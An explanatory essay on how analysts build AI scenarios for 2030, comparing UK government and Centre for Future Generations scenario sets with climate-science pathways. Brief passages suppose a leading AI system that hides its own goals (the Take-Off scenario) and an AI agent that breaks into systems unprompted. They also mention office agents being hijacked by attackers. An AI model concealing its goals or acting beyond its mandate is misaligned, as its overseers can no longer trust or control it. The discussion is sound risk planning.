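# Scenario frameworks for forecasting AI compute, capability and deployment

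## What a scenario framework is and why AI risk analyses use one

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, not a prediction. A scenario framework is a set of rules for building, varying and sharing a group of scenarios. Defence planners use scenarios to prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely each one is, and climate researchers use common scenarios to study impacts and policy. People planning for AI now need something similar. A health service that wants to protect its networks, or a grid operator deciding on new power lines, would like to know roughly what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and who will be running them, but nobody can currently say with much confidence.

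An AI scenario framework has to combine storylines and trajectories. A storyline is a narrative of who uses AI, for what, under which rules and with how much autonomy. A trajectory is a quantity followed over time, such as the amount of computation used to train the largest models. Most downstream analyses (studies that take a scenario as input, such as estimates of job losses or electricity demand) need both.

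### Forecast, projection and scenario

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes trouble, because each kind of statement can go wrong in a different way. An example about AI in 2030 needs one measure first. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It has nothing to do with how long the machine itself runs. Citing data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for February 2026. Everything else in these three statements is invented:

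- Forecast: there is a 70% chance that by February 2030 some AI system will have a time horizon of at least 190 hours on software tasks.
- Projection: if the time horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 12 months, then it will be 192 hours in February 2030.
- Scenario: in 2030 AI agents finish software projects that would take an engineer five weeks. Large firms use them daily, but courts hold the firms liable for whatever the agents break, so a person approves each change. The models that anyone can download are about a year behind the best ones, and criminals use those.

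If the horizon starts at H₀ and has a doubling time d, then after a time t it is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d). Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of one year gives 12 × 2⁴ = 192 hours after four years. A doubling time of six months gives 12 × 2⁸ = 3,072 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. Both calculations are correct, but they provide no evidence about which doubling time is right.

Readers can check a forecast against events, though a single outcome cannot refute a claim of 70%. They have to collect many forecasts and check their calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. A projection can contain an arithmetical mistake or rest on a bad model, but if its premise never comes true, it is irrelevant rather than false. Readers can judge a scenario by whether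 its parts are consistent with each other and whether working through it changes anybody's plans.

Climate science has long had these distinctions in writing. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research, defines a projection as a potential future evolution of some quantity, conditional on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". It defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. The *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do, and a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to an emissions scenario. A projection is therefore what a model produces when it is given a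 scenario.

In AI, the distinctions between projections, forecasts and scenarios are less clear. A projection becomes a forecast as soon as somebody attaches a probability to its premises, and authors don't always say when they do this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and RAND's staff checked, advises planners to treat even forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns very little about whether a given action would change that chance.

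### From compute to harm

A risk analysis for 2030 has to trace how machines in data centres could lead to damage in the world, through five stages: compute, capability, deployment, exposure and harm.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run AI systems. Analysts usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Because programmers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer steps, a raw count understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the raw count by how many times more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. If a developer trains with ten times as many FLOP as in the base year, and algorithms have become five times as efficient, effective compute has increased fiftyfold.

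Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The time horizon is one measure. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. A combined score is useful because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Compute and capability are related, but Sarma and colleagues warn that compute does not uniquely determine capability, so they treat compute thresholds as a rough policy heuristic at best.

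Deployment means how widely people adopt AI systems, who has access to them, and how much the systems may do without human approval. The gap between capability and deployment can be large. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. They also point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

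A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how far apart such answers can be. The median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap probably reflects both the time that deployment takes and the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues list it among the survey's framing effects, where a change of wording changes the answer.

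The vocabulary of climate risk carries over fairly well to the last two links of the AI chain. The IPCC defines exposure as the presence of people, services, infrastructure or other assets in places where something could harm them, and vulnerability as their propensity to be harmed. Risk comes from the interaction of exposure and vulnerability with a hazard, and human decisions can change each of the three over time. In the AI chain, vulnerability applies at the step between exposure and harm.

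### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2030

Suppose a ministry asks how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks will do in its country in 2030. The analyst has to settle at least the following.

1. Compute. Do developers keep getting more chips and electricity, or does a war or a credit squeeze interrupt the supply?
2. Capability. Can the resulting models find an unknown flaw in a program, write the code that exploits it and carry an intrusion through to the end, or only help a skilled person do so faster?
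3. Deployment. Do attackers have these models, in particular as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run? How many defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws first?
4. Exposure. How many hospitals, banks and councils run software that an attacker can reach? AI-written code may contain fewer bugs, but an AI agent with access to a company's e-mail is also a new thing to hijack.
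5. Harm. What does a successful intrusion cost, given the backups and emergency plans of 2030?

An analyst who skips a link still makes an assumption about it. For example, an analyst who multiplies today's losses by some factor for better AI assumes that attackers' access, the number of reachable systems and the cost of an intrusion all stay the same.

The errors also compound. Suppose the estimate is a product of five factors, one per link, and each could plausibly be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 243 (3⁵). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the comparable margin is roughly a factor of 12 (3^√5, if each factor follows a lognormal distribution). Real links are unlikely to be independent. For example, cheap, widely available models would give attackers better tools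 and also put more AI agents into offices, where attackers can target them. A scenario can at least describe that kind of dependence, which a table of separate ranges misses.

Two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 illustrate the point about deployment. Both score 1 out of 5 on AI capability. In Slow Burn, defence generally keeps up with attack, and security scores 4. In Open Frontier, downloadable models have nearly caught up with closed ones, attack generally outpaces defence, and security scores 2. Experts constructed these scenarios, which don't prove that the world works this way. But if both are plausible, a capability figure for 2030 isn't enough to answer the ministry's question. Cyberattack may also be a harder case than unemployment, for example, because a few well-equipped groups can do great damage long before most firms have adopted AI.

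### Deep uncertainty

The obvious reply is to put the most likely value at each link and add an error bar. That works where people broadly agree on how the system behaves and on the odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses that name for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the models that relate the main driving forces to each other
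- the probability distributions for the important variables
- how to value the possible outcomes

The Government Office for Science's definition of deep uncertainty also includes cases where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The roll of a die is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone can list the six outcomes and agrees on the odds. There is no agreed list of outcomes for AI in 2030. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to unclear definitions of human-level AI, but they report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions about timing and risk.

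The Government Office for Science also holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering data or calculating probabilities, which seems too sweeping for the AI chain as a whole. Sarma and colleagues find a real predictive signal in compute trends, which follow from hardware economics and investments companies are already making. Uncertainty probably deepens along the chain, so an analyst can say something useful about chip supply two years ahead but much less about how courts, criminals and hospital managers will respond to what those chips make possible.

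### Stress-testing a policy

In the training course *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, Lempert and Miro call the ordinary way of planning "predict-then-act", in which the planner estimates future conditions and then chooses the option that does best under them. They consider this a good method when uncertainties are small. Under deep uncertainty it can fail, because the planner has optimised for a single future that may not occur.

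Stress-testing turns the order round. The planner starts with the policy and asks how it would fare in each of several scenarios. A UK government template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), reduces this to a grid with options down the side, scenarios along the top and one of three verdicts in each cell. Filled in for the ministry's problem, with two made-up scenarios and made-up verdicts, it might look like this:

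| Policy option | Only a few companies hold the best models | Anyone can download near-best models |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers vet the users of models with strong hacking skills | Robust | Will not work |
| Pay for faster repair of flaws in hospital and council systems | Robust | Robust |
| Make firms report AI-assisted intrusions within three days | Robust | Modify (too many reports to read) |

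A planner who acted on a prediction of the first future might have spent the whole budget on vetting. The grid gives a reason to spend some of it on repairs, even if people disagree about the odds. The test is fair only if the scenarios don't already include the policy being tested, which is why the Government Office for Science leaves UK government intervention out of its own set.

A government will usually have more sensible-looking options than it can fund. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), where "capability" means what a government is able to do in a crisis, offers two criteria for choosing among them: value across many possible futures, and cheap protection against the most severe ones. It also recommends revisiting the choice whenever conditions cross signposts set in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest signposts such as AI systems completing software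 projects of several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

The verdicts in such a grid are judgements, and their value depends on which scenarios the columns cover. If every scenario has a human criminal behind the attack, the grid does not show how a policy would handle an AI agent that breaks into systems without anyone asking it to. A policy can pass in every column and still fail in a future that nobody included. The grid also carries no probabilities, so it cannot be used to choose between an option that does well in a likely future and one that does well in an unlikely but terrible one.

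### Three questions about AI scenario frameworks

How much a framework can do for AI risk analysis depends mostly on the answers to three questions.

- Can analysts separate the stories from the numbers? In a modular design, people build storylines and trajectories as separate parts, so that they can replace an outdated compute estimate without rewriting the story around it. This needs the parts to be reasonably independent, and they may not be. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption, while conceding that the two could come apart.
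- How good are the numbers? Compute and capability trajectories begin from measurements, but they have to run years past the last data point. Sarma and colleagues describe a field with few resolved forecasts on which to check anyone's calibration and little independent validation of its most influential models.
- Does sharing the numbers make analyses comparable? If one study puts the cyber losses of 2030 at £2 billion and another at £20 billion, a reader cannot tell whether the authors disagree about attackers or merely started from different versions of 2030. Common inputs would remove the second possibility, and the Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across government. The price is that a mistake in the common inputs would then run through every study that used them.

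## Building scenarios from a matrix of uncertainties

Planners usually build scenarios by picking a few uncertainties, giving each a small number of possible outcomes, and examining the combinations. The simplest version crosses two uncertainties with two outcomes each to produce four scenarios. General morphological analysis uses more uncertainties and removes combinations that make no sense. Cross-impact balance analysis also scores how strongly each outcome supports or hinders the others. The UK government and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, both built their AI scenarios using morphological analysis and considerable expert judgement.

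### Two axes and four cells

The two-axis matrix is a standard tool of corporate scenario planning. For the ministry that wants to know about AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2030, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the question and the date.
2. List the forces that could change the answer, such as chip supply, the hacking skill of AI models, who can download them, and how quickly hospitals repair their software.
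3. Rate each force for importance and for uncertainty. Forces that matter but are fairly predictable go into every scenario as background.
4. Choose two forces that are both important and uncertain, and that don't depend much on each other. Describe two contrasting outcomes for each.
5. Cross the outcomes and write a story for each of the four cells, including how the world gets there from today.

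If the ministry chose the speed of AI progress and access to the best models, its matrix might look like this:

| | A few companies hold the best models | Anyone can download near-best models |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Attackers get modest help, and companies close the accounts they catch | Attackers get the same modest help, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Fast progress | Very strong attack tools exist, mostly inside a few firms and governments | Criminal groups run very strong attack tools on their own machines |

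Much of the matrix's appeal is that four stories are few enough to remember and discuss in an afternoon. But the writer has to decide everything the two axes don't specify. For example, they don't specify whether defenders in the bottom right-hand cell use the same models to repair their systems first, so one author will write a disaster and another a stalemate. Making defence a third axis would settle this, but each extra two-way axis doubles the number of cells. Climate researchers also use a matrix, but theirs crosses storylines about society with levels of warming.

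### Deleting the combinations that make no sense

Morphological analysis starts with more cells than a two-axis framework and then removes most of them. The Centre for Future Generations chose this method because it can handle more than two dimensions, and cites its earlier use in Norwegian security planning.

Analysts first list the possible outcomes on every axis. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of outcomes, so six axes with five outcomes each give 5⁶ = 15,625 scenarios. That is too many to judge one by one, so analysts check whether each pair of outcomes from different axes could occur together. Six axes form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of outcomes, which makes 375 checks. Analysts then discard every scenario that contains an incompatible pair.

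Checking outcomes in pairs saves a lot of work, but it also gives each judgement a lot of weight. When every axis has two outcomes, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all scenarios. Pairwise checks can also miss contradictions, because three outcomes may be compatible in pairs but not all together.

### Scoring how outcomes affect each other

Judging each pair of outcomes only as compatible or incompatible also leaves out how strongly one affects the other. Highly capable AI, for example, probably makes strong security harder to achieve but not impossible. In cross-impact balance analysis, experts score how much each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome on the other axes, commonly on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination of one outcome per axis, they add up the scores that each possible outcome on an axis receives from the outcomes chosen on the other axes. The combination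 is consistent if the chosen outcome on every axis has the highest total or ties for it.

Here is a small example with three axes, each with two possible values. The Government Office for Science's 2026 report describes the direction of most of the effects. Their sizes are invented, as is the assumption that adoption funds further capability.

| If this holds | Effect on high capability | Effect on strong security | Effect on high adoption |
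|---|---|---|---|
| High capability | | −2 | +3 |
| Low capability | | +2 | −3 |
| Strong security | 0 | | +2 |
| Weak security | 0 | | −2 |
| High adoption | +1 | 0 | |
| Low adoption | −1 | 0 | |

The opposite outcomes (low capability, weak security, low adoption) get the same scores with the sign reversed. The hopeful combination of high capability, strong security and high adoption fails. High adoption gets 3 + 2 = 5 and high capability gets 1, so both pass, but strong security gets −2, which is lower than the +2 for weak security.

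Only two of the eight combinations pass. One has high capability, weak security and high adoption, and the other has low capability, strong security and low adoption. The hopeful combination needs an added influence from outside the table. If cooperation between governments becomes a fourth axis that contributes +3 to strong security, and nothing in the table affects cooperation, the hopeful combination passes with a security score of +1.

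The result is also very sensitive to the scores. If capability's effect on adoption is scored 1 instead of 3, no combination passes. Experts can at least see from this which score to debate. But a full table for six axes with five outcomes each needs 750 scores, and experts would probably be guessing at many of them. Neither the UK government nor the Centre for Future Generations describes using this method, although the UK team did map how its uncertainties affect each other.

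### The first UK set

The first edition of the UK scenarios is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The team worked quickly to have results in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It clustered 27 smaller uncertainties into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

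Some developments seemed likely enough to assume in every scenario, including that the best models would keep improving for the next few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front.

For each of the five uncertainties, the team then wrote two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for 2030. On the capability axis, these ranged from systems that would answer requests under human oversight and not improve themselves to an early form of artificial general intelligence that could act without human input and set its own goals. GO-Science called this split an "unrealistically binary simplification" and accepted it only to narrow down the list before putting the detail back.

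Five axes with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then chose five by vote to become full narratives: Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, and AI Disappoints.

Four judgements can eliminate 19 of 32 scenarios. Suppose there are five axes, A to E, each either high or low, and analysts forbid only high A with high B, high B with high C, high C with high D, and high D with high E. That leaves 13 combinations. GO-Science's own rejections may have been quite different, but with five axes, wrongly judging one pair impossible can remove up to eight scenarios before anybody votes.

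### The 2026 edition

The Government Office for Science says the June 2026 set uses the same methodology, though the elimination and vote it describes took place in 2023. For the update, the team kept most of the framework, rewrote the evidence and revised the scenarios through workshops and peer review. It made labour displacement a sixth axis, to separate how widely people use AI from how that use affects jobs. It also moved constraints such as compute from the access axis to the capability axis.

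Each axis now runs from 1 to 5. On labour displacement, 5 means the most displacement, so a high score isn't always good news.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
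| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These labels are rough. Annex C, which compares the two editions, gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the narrative gives it a 3.

Annex A describes the three capability trajectories behind the scores:

- Slowdown (1): in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, AI systems complete tasks that would take an experienced person days. They still need people to step in from time to time, and they speed up AI research without fully automating it.
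- Continuation (3): AI systems match an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects of a month or longer. They automate a large part of AI research, but with diminishing returns as compute and good data run short.
- Take-off (5): AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and can pursue goals over any length of time. Automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement.

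AI progress slows in two narratives. In Slow Burn, technical limits and shortages of compute and data hold back progress after 2028, and companies adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the chip supply, cheap open-weight models catch up, and AI is adopted as fast as the internet was.

Two more scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, share the continuation. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate and unemployment reaches recession levels. The trajectories still differ slightly, since these capabilities are in place "by 2030" in Augmented Growth and from 2029 in Transformation Economy.

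So the grid covers only some combinations of the axes. A reader can compare two scenarios with the same level of capability, but they differ on all five other axes. If the ministry finds more cyber damage in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn, it can't tell from those two scenarios whether wider access, weaker security, heavier use or colder relations between governments caused the difference.

The only narrative for the take-off trajectory combines extreme capability with an AI arms race, a leading system that hides its own goals, and developers who have stopped releasing open-weight models. No scenario in the set shows what happens if criminals can download systems of that strength, or if equally strong systems reliably do what their operators want. A reader may easily conclude that these harms come with the capability, when the authors chose to combine them.

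The first edition covered slightly more of this ground. Unpredictable Advanced AI had highly capable open-source models and scored 1 on safety, while Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which society was rapidly coming to depend on highly capable general systems, scored 4. In 2026 the Government Office for Science merged the two into Take-Off because they overlapped, and added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. That is sensible if the set is limited to five scenarios, but it removed the contrast in safety at the top of the capability scale.

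In fairness, the UK team never claimed to cover everything. It says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, and it offers the trajectories in Annex A for use on their own. A department could therefore write the missing take-off scenarios itself, though they would not have gone through the same workshops and review as the published five.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations started with more parameters. It listed 25 that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other causally. It defined each one fairly precisely as a yes-or-no question. For example, "Powerful open-weight models" means that the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP are public, and "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold.

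Nine such parameters allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team worked through pairs and triplets, discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten initial narratives. Unlike the UK team, it published examples of what it discarded and why, so outsiders can challenge its decisions. At least two of the discarded examples are worth reconsidering.

- The team ruled out a clear front-runner (a developer at least a year ahead of all others) together with a narrow American lead over China (less than a year), unless there is an international agreement. If the front-runner is American, this is simple arithmetic. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, then the American lead is also less than a year, since there isn't one. Read literally, the rule deletes that future as well.
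- The team left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, and says that it did so even though this outcome is plausible. It found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios down. A government that tests a ban on open-weight models against such a set will mostly see futures in which the ban has something to prevent.

The second problem is milder in the finished narratives, which changed a good deal after expert feedback. In one, open AI agents that are slightly behind the best ones give users a useful alternative to the big American platforms.

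*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off). The Centre presents them as resting on two key variables: whether AI-automated research brings fast or gradual progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. This resembles a two-axis matrix, but the process behind the scenarios was more complex, and the variables serve more to arrange the finished scenarios than to generate them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced AI*, the paper version of the scenarios, that the two dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

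Each scenario then splits into two endings. In Plateau, progress is slowing when a fictional company gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the gains are modest and AI share prices collapse, but useful products keep spreading. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases an open-weight model of similar strength four months later. Outsiders remove the open model's safeguards by December 2027, followed by a wave of automated hacking.

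A fork makes it easy to see where two futures diverge. But this one changes both how capable the models are and who can get them, so the ministry still couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The UK set has separate axes for AI uptake and job losses, but the Centre left both out of its nine parameters because it thinks they mostly follow from capability, competition and safety. Its team wrote each scenario's narrative first, then chose a starting growth rate for the largest training run to match, from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 times in Take-off.

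### Axes that move together

The UK glossary says that axes of uncertainty should be independent of each other, but the six uncertainties in Annex B are not. The Government Office for Science describes links there between 13 of the 15 possible pairs. It states no link between labour displacement and either access or global cooperation.

If the axes move together, some cells of the matrix describe barely plausible worlds, and scenarios that look varied may repeat one underlying difference. Defenders of morphological analysis would say they test for consistency for this reason. Some projects have also tried to reduce the overlap. The UK separated labour displacement from adoption, and the Centre for Future Generations filtered its parameters for causal independence.

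The reply works for impossible combinations, but less well for tendencies. Transformation Economy, for example, scores 4 on security and 1 on global cooperation. According to Annex B, higher capability and lower cooperation both tend to weaken security, while concentrated access tends to strengthen it, since closed models have more safeguards. The scenario may be coherent, but only if the effect of concentrated access is strong or something else offsets the other two (the narrative credits technical research). A yes-or-no test doesn't measure the strength of these effects, but a cross-impact table would include at least rough estimates.

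### Choosing by vote

In 2023, the experts chose the five scenarios that they found sufficiently diverse and interesting. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, and a different group could easily have chosen another set. Voting may also favour dramatic scenarios over dull ones. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario, so the experts could not choose one.

A planner stress-testing a policy needs futures that strain it in different ways, so the scenarios don't have to be a representative sample of what could happen. More than 70 experts contributed to the first UK edition, and both UK editions were peer reviewed. The UK and the Centre both declined to say how likely their scenarios are, so votes for scenarios shouldn't be read as probabilities. The Centre held no vote, but its selection still depended on judgment. Its own staff decided which clusters were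 "must-have" scenarios, and 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts.

Selecting scenarios becomes a problem when readers treat agreement among them as evidence. The Government Office for Science presents the key findings of its 2026 edition as themes that recur across most or all of its futures, and the first is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. But it had defined even the lowest score on the capability axis as substantially more capable than today's systems, so this theme was bound to recur. The finding is very probably right given the separate evidence in Annex B, but its recurrence across the scenarios adds no further support.

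### Extremes that are not limits

The ends of a 1 to 5 scale can be set wrongly, even though the scale appears to cover everything that could happen. In the first edition, the low outcome for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response". By June 2026, with more than three years to go, the Government Office for Science was describing agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with little human help, and citing their 12-hour time horizon. AI had already passed the bottom of the axis, and anyone who had planned for AI Disappoints as the mildest possible case would have been caught out.

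The Office says explicitly that its scores are not absolute minima or maxima. A 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. Readers can easily miss this once the scores are in a chart. The Office has also redrawn the axes in light of new evidence. The scale only ranks outcomes, so the step from 1 to 3 on capability may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 5, which makes averages of these scores fairly meaningless.

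### Does more capability bring more adoption?

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be adopted more widely, because better systems are more reliable, people trust reliable systems and find more uses for them, and firms that hold back lose out to competitors. Both narratives with a capability score of 1 have an adoption score of 3 or less, while all three with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5. When the Department of Health and Social Care chose the three high-capability narratives for its own exercise, it therefore ended up with three futures in which AI spreads quickly.

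The assumption is reasonable as a tendency. The Government Office for Science also lists conditions for the high-adoption scenarios: investment in compute must accelerate, AI must become much cheaper than employing a person for the same job, organisations must change how they work, and neither regulation nor a public backlash can get in the way. Any of these conditions could fail while capability kept rising. Judging by the Office's figures, the gap between capability and adoption can be wide. Only about one firm in four uses AI as of 2026, and in those firms less than a third of employees do.

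The Office does acknowledge that tight restrictions on access, or legal and cultural barriers, could hold adoption down, which could also mean fewer lost jobs. But it describes that future in a paragraph on limitations and does not write a narrative for it, so a department that tests its policies against the five scenarios will not test them against low adoption.

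## How climate research separated storylines from numerical pathways

In the UK's AI scenarios, each narrative comes with its own level of capability, so a department can't easily change one and keep the other. Climate researchers had a similar problem in the 2000s, and they responded by describing societies and calculating warming separately, then combining the two in a matrix. They did this mainly because people who study floods and harvests had to wait years for other researchers' results. The framework is probably the best-developed example of modular scenario design, and researchers have used it long enough to find its weak points.

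### The emissions scenarios of 2000

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), usually known as SRES (for Special Report on Emissions Scenarios), starts from four storylines:

- A1: Economies grow very fast, poor regions catch up with rich ones, and world population peaks in mid-century.
- A2: Regions go their own way, population keeps rising, and new technology spreads slowly.
- B1: Population follows the same path as in A1, but economies move towards services and clean technology, and countries look for global solutions.
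- B2: Countries look for local solutions, with moderate growth in population and income.

Six modelling teams turned these storylines into 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. They used integrated assessment models, which are simplified computer models of population, the economy, energy and land use. The terms of reference ruled out new climate policy in any scenario. The IPCC gave no scenario a probability, a decision some researchers disputed.

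The work then passed from one research community to the next:

1. The storylines supply figures for population, economic growth and technology.
2. Integrated assessment models turn those figures into emissions.
3. Further calculations give the concentration of each gas in the atmosphere and its warming influence.
4. Climate models calculate temperature, rainfall and sea ice.
5. Impact researchers estimate what happens to crops, coasts and health.

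*The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes the delays this caused. Work on SRES began in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC's 2001 report included the first climate results based on SRES, but its chapters on impacts still relied on scenarios from 1992. A fuller set of climate results and impact studies did not appear until the 2007 report. By then, newer climate models had also produced results for that report, and these didn't match the older results used in the impact studies.

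The IPCC also told users not to mix parts of different SRES scenarios, for example by combining the population of one with the economic growth of another. This kept each scenario consistent, but it meant that users could not replace a single outdated number on its own.

### Different societies, similar emissions

The SRES figures themselves suggested a way out. Emissions of carbon dioxide (CO₂) from energy are the product of four things:

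CO₂ = people × output per person × energy per unit of output × CO₂ per unit of energy

The same product can come from very different factors. The modellers also divided A1 into groups with different energy systems, including a fossil-heavy one (A1FI) and a mostly non-fossil one (A1T). These are the IPCC's figures for 2100 in three illustrative scenarios, with output per person calculated from them:

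| In 2100 | A1FI | A2 | A1T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 7.1 | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| World output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | 525 | 243 | 550 |
| Output per person (1990 dollars) | 74,000 | 16,000 | 79,000 |
| Primary energy (exajoules a year) | 2,073 | 1,717 | 2,021 |
| Share of coal in primary energy | 29% | 53% | 1% |

A2 has twice as many people as A1FI, with less than a quarter of the income per person. It uses somewhat less energy but gets much more of it from coal, so both worlds end the century with very high emissions. A1T has almost the same population, income and energy use as A1FI, but its emissions are far lower. We can therefore infer fairly little about a society from its emissions, and knowing its wealth and population isn't enough to predict them.

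### Starting from the warming influence

In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission another set of scenarios, which left the job to the research community. Researchers chose to start in the middle of the chain, with radiative forcing. This is the change in the balance between the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere, here measured against pre-industrial conditions in watts per square metre (W/m²). For CO₂, a standard approximation is:

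F ≈ 5.35 × ln(C / 278)

Here C is the concentration in parts per million and 278 is roughly the pre-industrial level. Each doubling of C adds about 3.7 W/m². Scientists can include methane and other substances by converting them to CO₂-equivalent, the amount of CO₂ with the same effect.

The researchers then chose four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), named after their approximate forcing:

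| Pathway | Radiative forcing (W/m²) | CO₂-equivalent (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | Above 8.5 in 2100 and rising | Above 1,370 in 2100 |
| RCP6.0 | Levels off at about 6 after 2100 | About 850 |
| RCP4.5 | Levels off at about 4.5 after 2100 | About 650 |
| RCP2.6 | Peaks at about 3 before 2100, then falls | Peaks at about 490 |

The formula matches the table. For example, 650 parts per million gives 5.35 × ln(650/278), or about 4.5 W/m².

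This stage required no new storylines. According to Moss and colleagues, the researchers considered 324 published scenarios, found 32 that met their criteria and had usable data, and picked one for each level of forcing. They wanted an even number of pathways because people tend to treat the middle one in an odd-numbered set as the best estimate. "Representative" means that each pathway stands for many possible scenarios with the same forcing.

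Climate modellers could then run the four pathways without waiting for the storylines, while other researchers worked out what kinds of society might lead to them.

### Societies without new climate policy

The descriptions of society became the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which O'Neill and colleagues set out in 2014. The five SSPs are placed along two axes: how hard it would be for each society to cut emissions, and how hard it would be for it to adapt to a changed climate.

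| Pathway | Society | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Inequality falls, and people use less energy and material | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Past trends broadly continue | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Nationalism returns, and economies and education stagnate | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4, Inequality | A high-tech elite pulls away from a poor majority | Easier | Hard |
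| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Economies grow fast on cheap fossil fuels | Hard | Easier |

The UK's AI scenarios use axes such as capability and access, which are causes of later events. The SSP axes instead describe how hard it would be for people to respond to climate change. This makes the set convenient for studying climate policy but less so for other questions. Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues note in *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios* (2024) that the set has limited room for topics such as equity or deliberately shrinking the economy.

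Each SSP includes figures for population, urbanisation and economic output, but no new climate policy. In 2014, Kriegler and colleagues proposed adding shared policy assumptions, which specify details such as how soon countries act and whether they all charge the same price for emitting carbon. In one of the newest scenarios, rich countries charge more than poor ones in 2030, and prices converge worldwide by 2070. Adding different policies to the same SSP produces different emissions, and therefore different levels of forcing.

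### One row and one column

The matrix has societies down the side and levels of forcing along the top. A label such as SSP2-4.5 identifies the cell for a middle-of-the-road society with enough climate policy to end the century with forcing of about 4.5 W/m². Meinshausen and colleagues credit the matrix to Moss and to van Vuuren and their co-authors. In 2017, Riahi and colleagues reported a full set of numbers for it from six integrated assessment models.

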